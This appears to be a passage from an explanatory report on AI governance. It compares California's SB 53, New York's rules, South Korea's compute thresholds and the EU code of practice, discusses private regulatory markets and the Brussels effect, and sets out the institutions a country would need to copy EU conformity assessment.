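| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with binding duties | Send a safety framework and model reports to the AI Office | Required of signatories, with exceptions |

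The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what it will do if so. It must follow that framework and must not make misleading statements about the risks from its models.

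The law does not set the level of safety, so a company could comply by publishing a lenient framework and following it, much as the CV company could have chosen a low threshold for its bias test. But the framework is public, unlike the CV company's technical file. Researchers can compare developers' thresholds and object to the weakest, though they cannot tell from the framework whether a company ran its tests properly. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

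California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. For companies this large, bad publicity is probably a greater threat than the fine, but only if someone discovers the violation. California protects employees who report dangers, which may be its best substitute for an outside inspector.

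South Korea's rules for these models also begin at a threshold of computing power. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called the safety duties in these rules a world first. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it could miss dangerous models if developers learn to train equally capable ones with less computing power.

The EU code of practice gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It is the only one of these four that calls for outside evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives companies less reason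 to help train or fund more of them.

The code also covers how a company is organised. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. For example, the person who wants to release a model in time for a product launch should not be the only one who confirms that its safety tests were adequate. These requirements are closer to a quality management system than to an assessment of one product, and they fit the argument for auditing developers as whole companies.

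*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition would encourage the regulators to find cheaper and better methods than a ministry could write into law.

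A California bill, SB 813, adapted the idea in 2025. The state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The bill stalled that year.

The scheme has the same conflict of interest as the old audit system in Gujarat. Clark and Hadfield expect the government to revoke the licences of regulators that miss their targets. This could work for frequent, visible harms such as collisions between self-driving cars. A target for catastrophes is much harder to use, since a verifier could do poor work for ten years without one happening. Legal protection for certified companies would make bad certificates more harmful, because they could prevent injured people from getting compensation.

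### Testing the "Brussels effect"

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread through the power of the EU's market. Companies may follow European rules everywhere because making one version of a product costs less than making several. Governments may then adopt similar laws, partly because companies that already comply want their competitors to face the same costs.

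The second kind has happened least where the theory might predict it most. The UK trades heavily with the EU and applied EU product laws until recently, but it has not copied the AI Act. British companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe will have to comply anyway, so the EU's market power may even reduce the need for a British law. South Korea adopted a high-risk category without the conformity assessment. Colorado retreated after the EU postponed its own deadlines.

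Vietnam's law is the best example of European influence, but it is weak evidence that Europe's market power caused that influence. A Vietnamese company that exports AI to Germany must follow the AI Act whatever Vietnamese law requires. Vietnamese legislators may have used the Act because it saved them from drafting a detailed text themselves. Their list of high-risk systems also reflects local priorities such as aviation and ethnic policy, which would be surprising if exporters to Europe had driven the choice.

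It is too early to know whether companies will apply the high-risk rules worldwide. The company that makes the CV tool could go either way. After retraining its model for Ireland, it may well sell the fairer version in the United States too, to avoid maintaining two models. But recruiters considered slightly fewer of the people on the corrected shortlist suitable, so an American customer might ask for the old version. Software companies can offer different versions far more cheaply than carmakers can.

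Companies can export a safer product without giving the importing country the means to check that it is safer. If the fairer model spread to the United States, for example, American authorities would gain no right to read its technical documentation, and applicants there would have no new authority to complain to.

### What a country would need in order to copy it

A legislature can translate the AI Act in a few months, but building the institutions behind it takes longer. A country would need five things before its conformity assessment procedure could work as intended.

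Before requiring outside assessment, a country would need accreditation, or another way of checking assessors, and enough work to keep those assessors in business. Vietnam requires outside certification for six kinds of system. If these produce only five applications a year, no firm is likely to employ a full-time specialist in each kind. A small country could accept foreign assessors or share a testing centre with its neighbours.

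A country that adopted this model would also need standards, most of which Europe has yet to finish. Meanwhile, it could write its own simple rules for the most important tests, such as a common method for comparing shortlisting rates in hiring. These rules would not cover everything, but companies could start using them years earlier.

Inspectors may cost less than governments fear. If a country had 400 self-assessed systems and a proper inspection took one person three weeks, inspecting a random tenth of the systems each year would take 120 weeks of work, or about three inspectors. Inspecting every system every two years would take about 14 inspectors. The larger difficulty, as with outside assessors, is competing with AI companies for qualified staff.

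The effect of sanctions depends on the size of the market as well as the fine. In the earlier example, compliance cost a small firm €480,000 over five years. If the firm expected to earn only €250,000 in a country over that period, it would leave rather than comply. A company that already had a European file would pay much less, for translation and local tests. Vietnam's decree helps by recognising equivalent international documentation for its classification dossiers. Small countries can therefore benefit from documentation that companies have already had to produce for the European market.

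Mutual recognition would let a company use one assessment in several countries. Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU to work as notified bodies, and Vietnam's law encourages cooperation on recognising assessment results. Self-assessed systems, however, have no independent certificate to recognise. A country that accepted the provider's declaration would have to trust both the provider and foreign inspectors, who may never have checked the declaration.

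Recognition also has a technical limit, because a test on Irish CVs is weak evidence of how a tool treats Vietnamese applicants. A sensible agreement would accept foreign evidence about security, logging and company procedures, but require new tests wherever the people or data differ.

So far, countries have mostly copied the parts of the model that need the fewest institutions. They have most often adopted high-risk categories, followed by record-keeping, impact assessments and incident reports. Hardly any have adopted outside assessors, standards that create a presumption of conformity, or well-staffed inspectorates.

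Some of these parts are useful alone. A regulator can learn about a dangerous product from incident reports even if nobody assessed it before sale, and a dated test report can help a court decide what a company knew. A high-risk label does little without attached duties. Self-assessment without inspectors is probably the worst part to copy alone, because customers may trust a declaration that nobody has checked.
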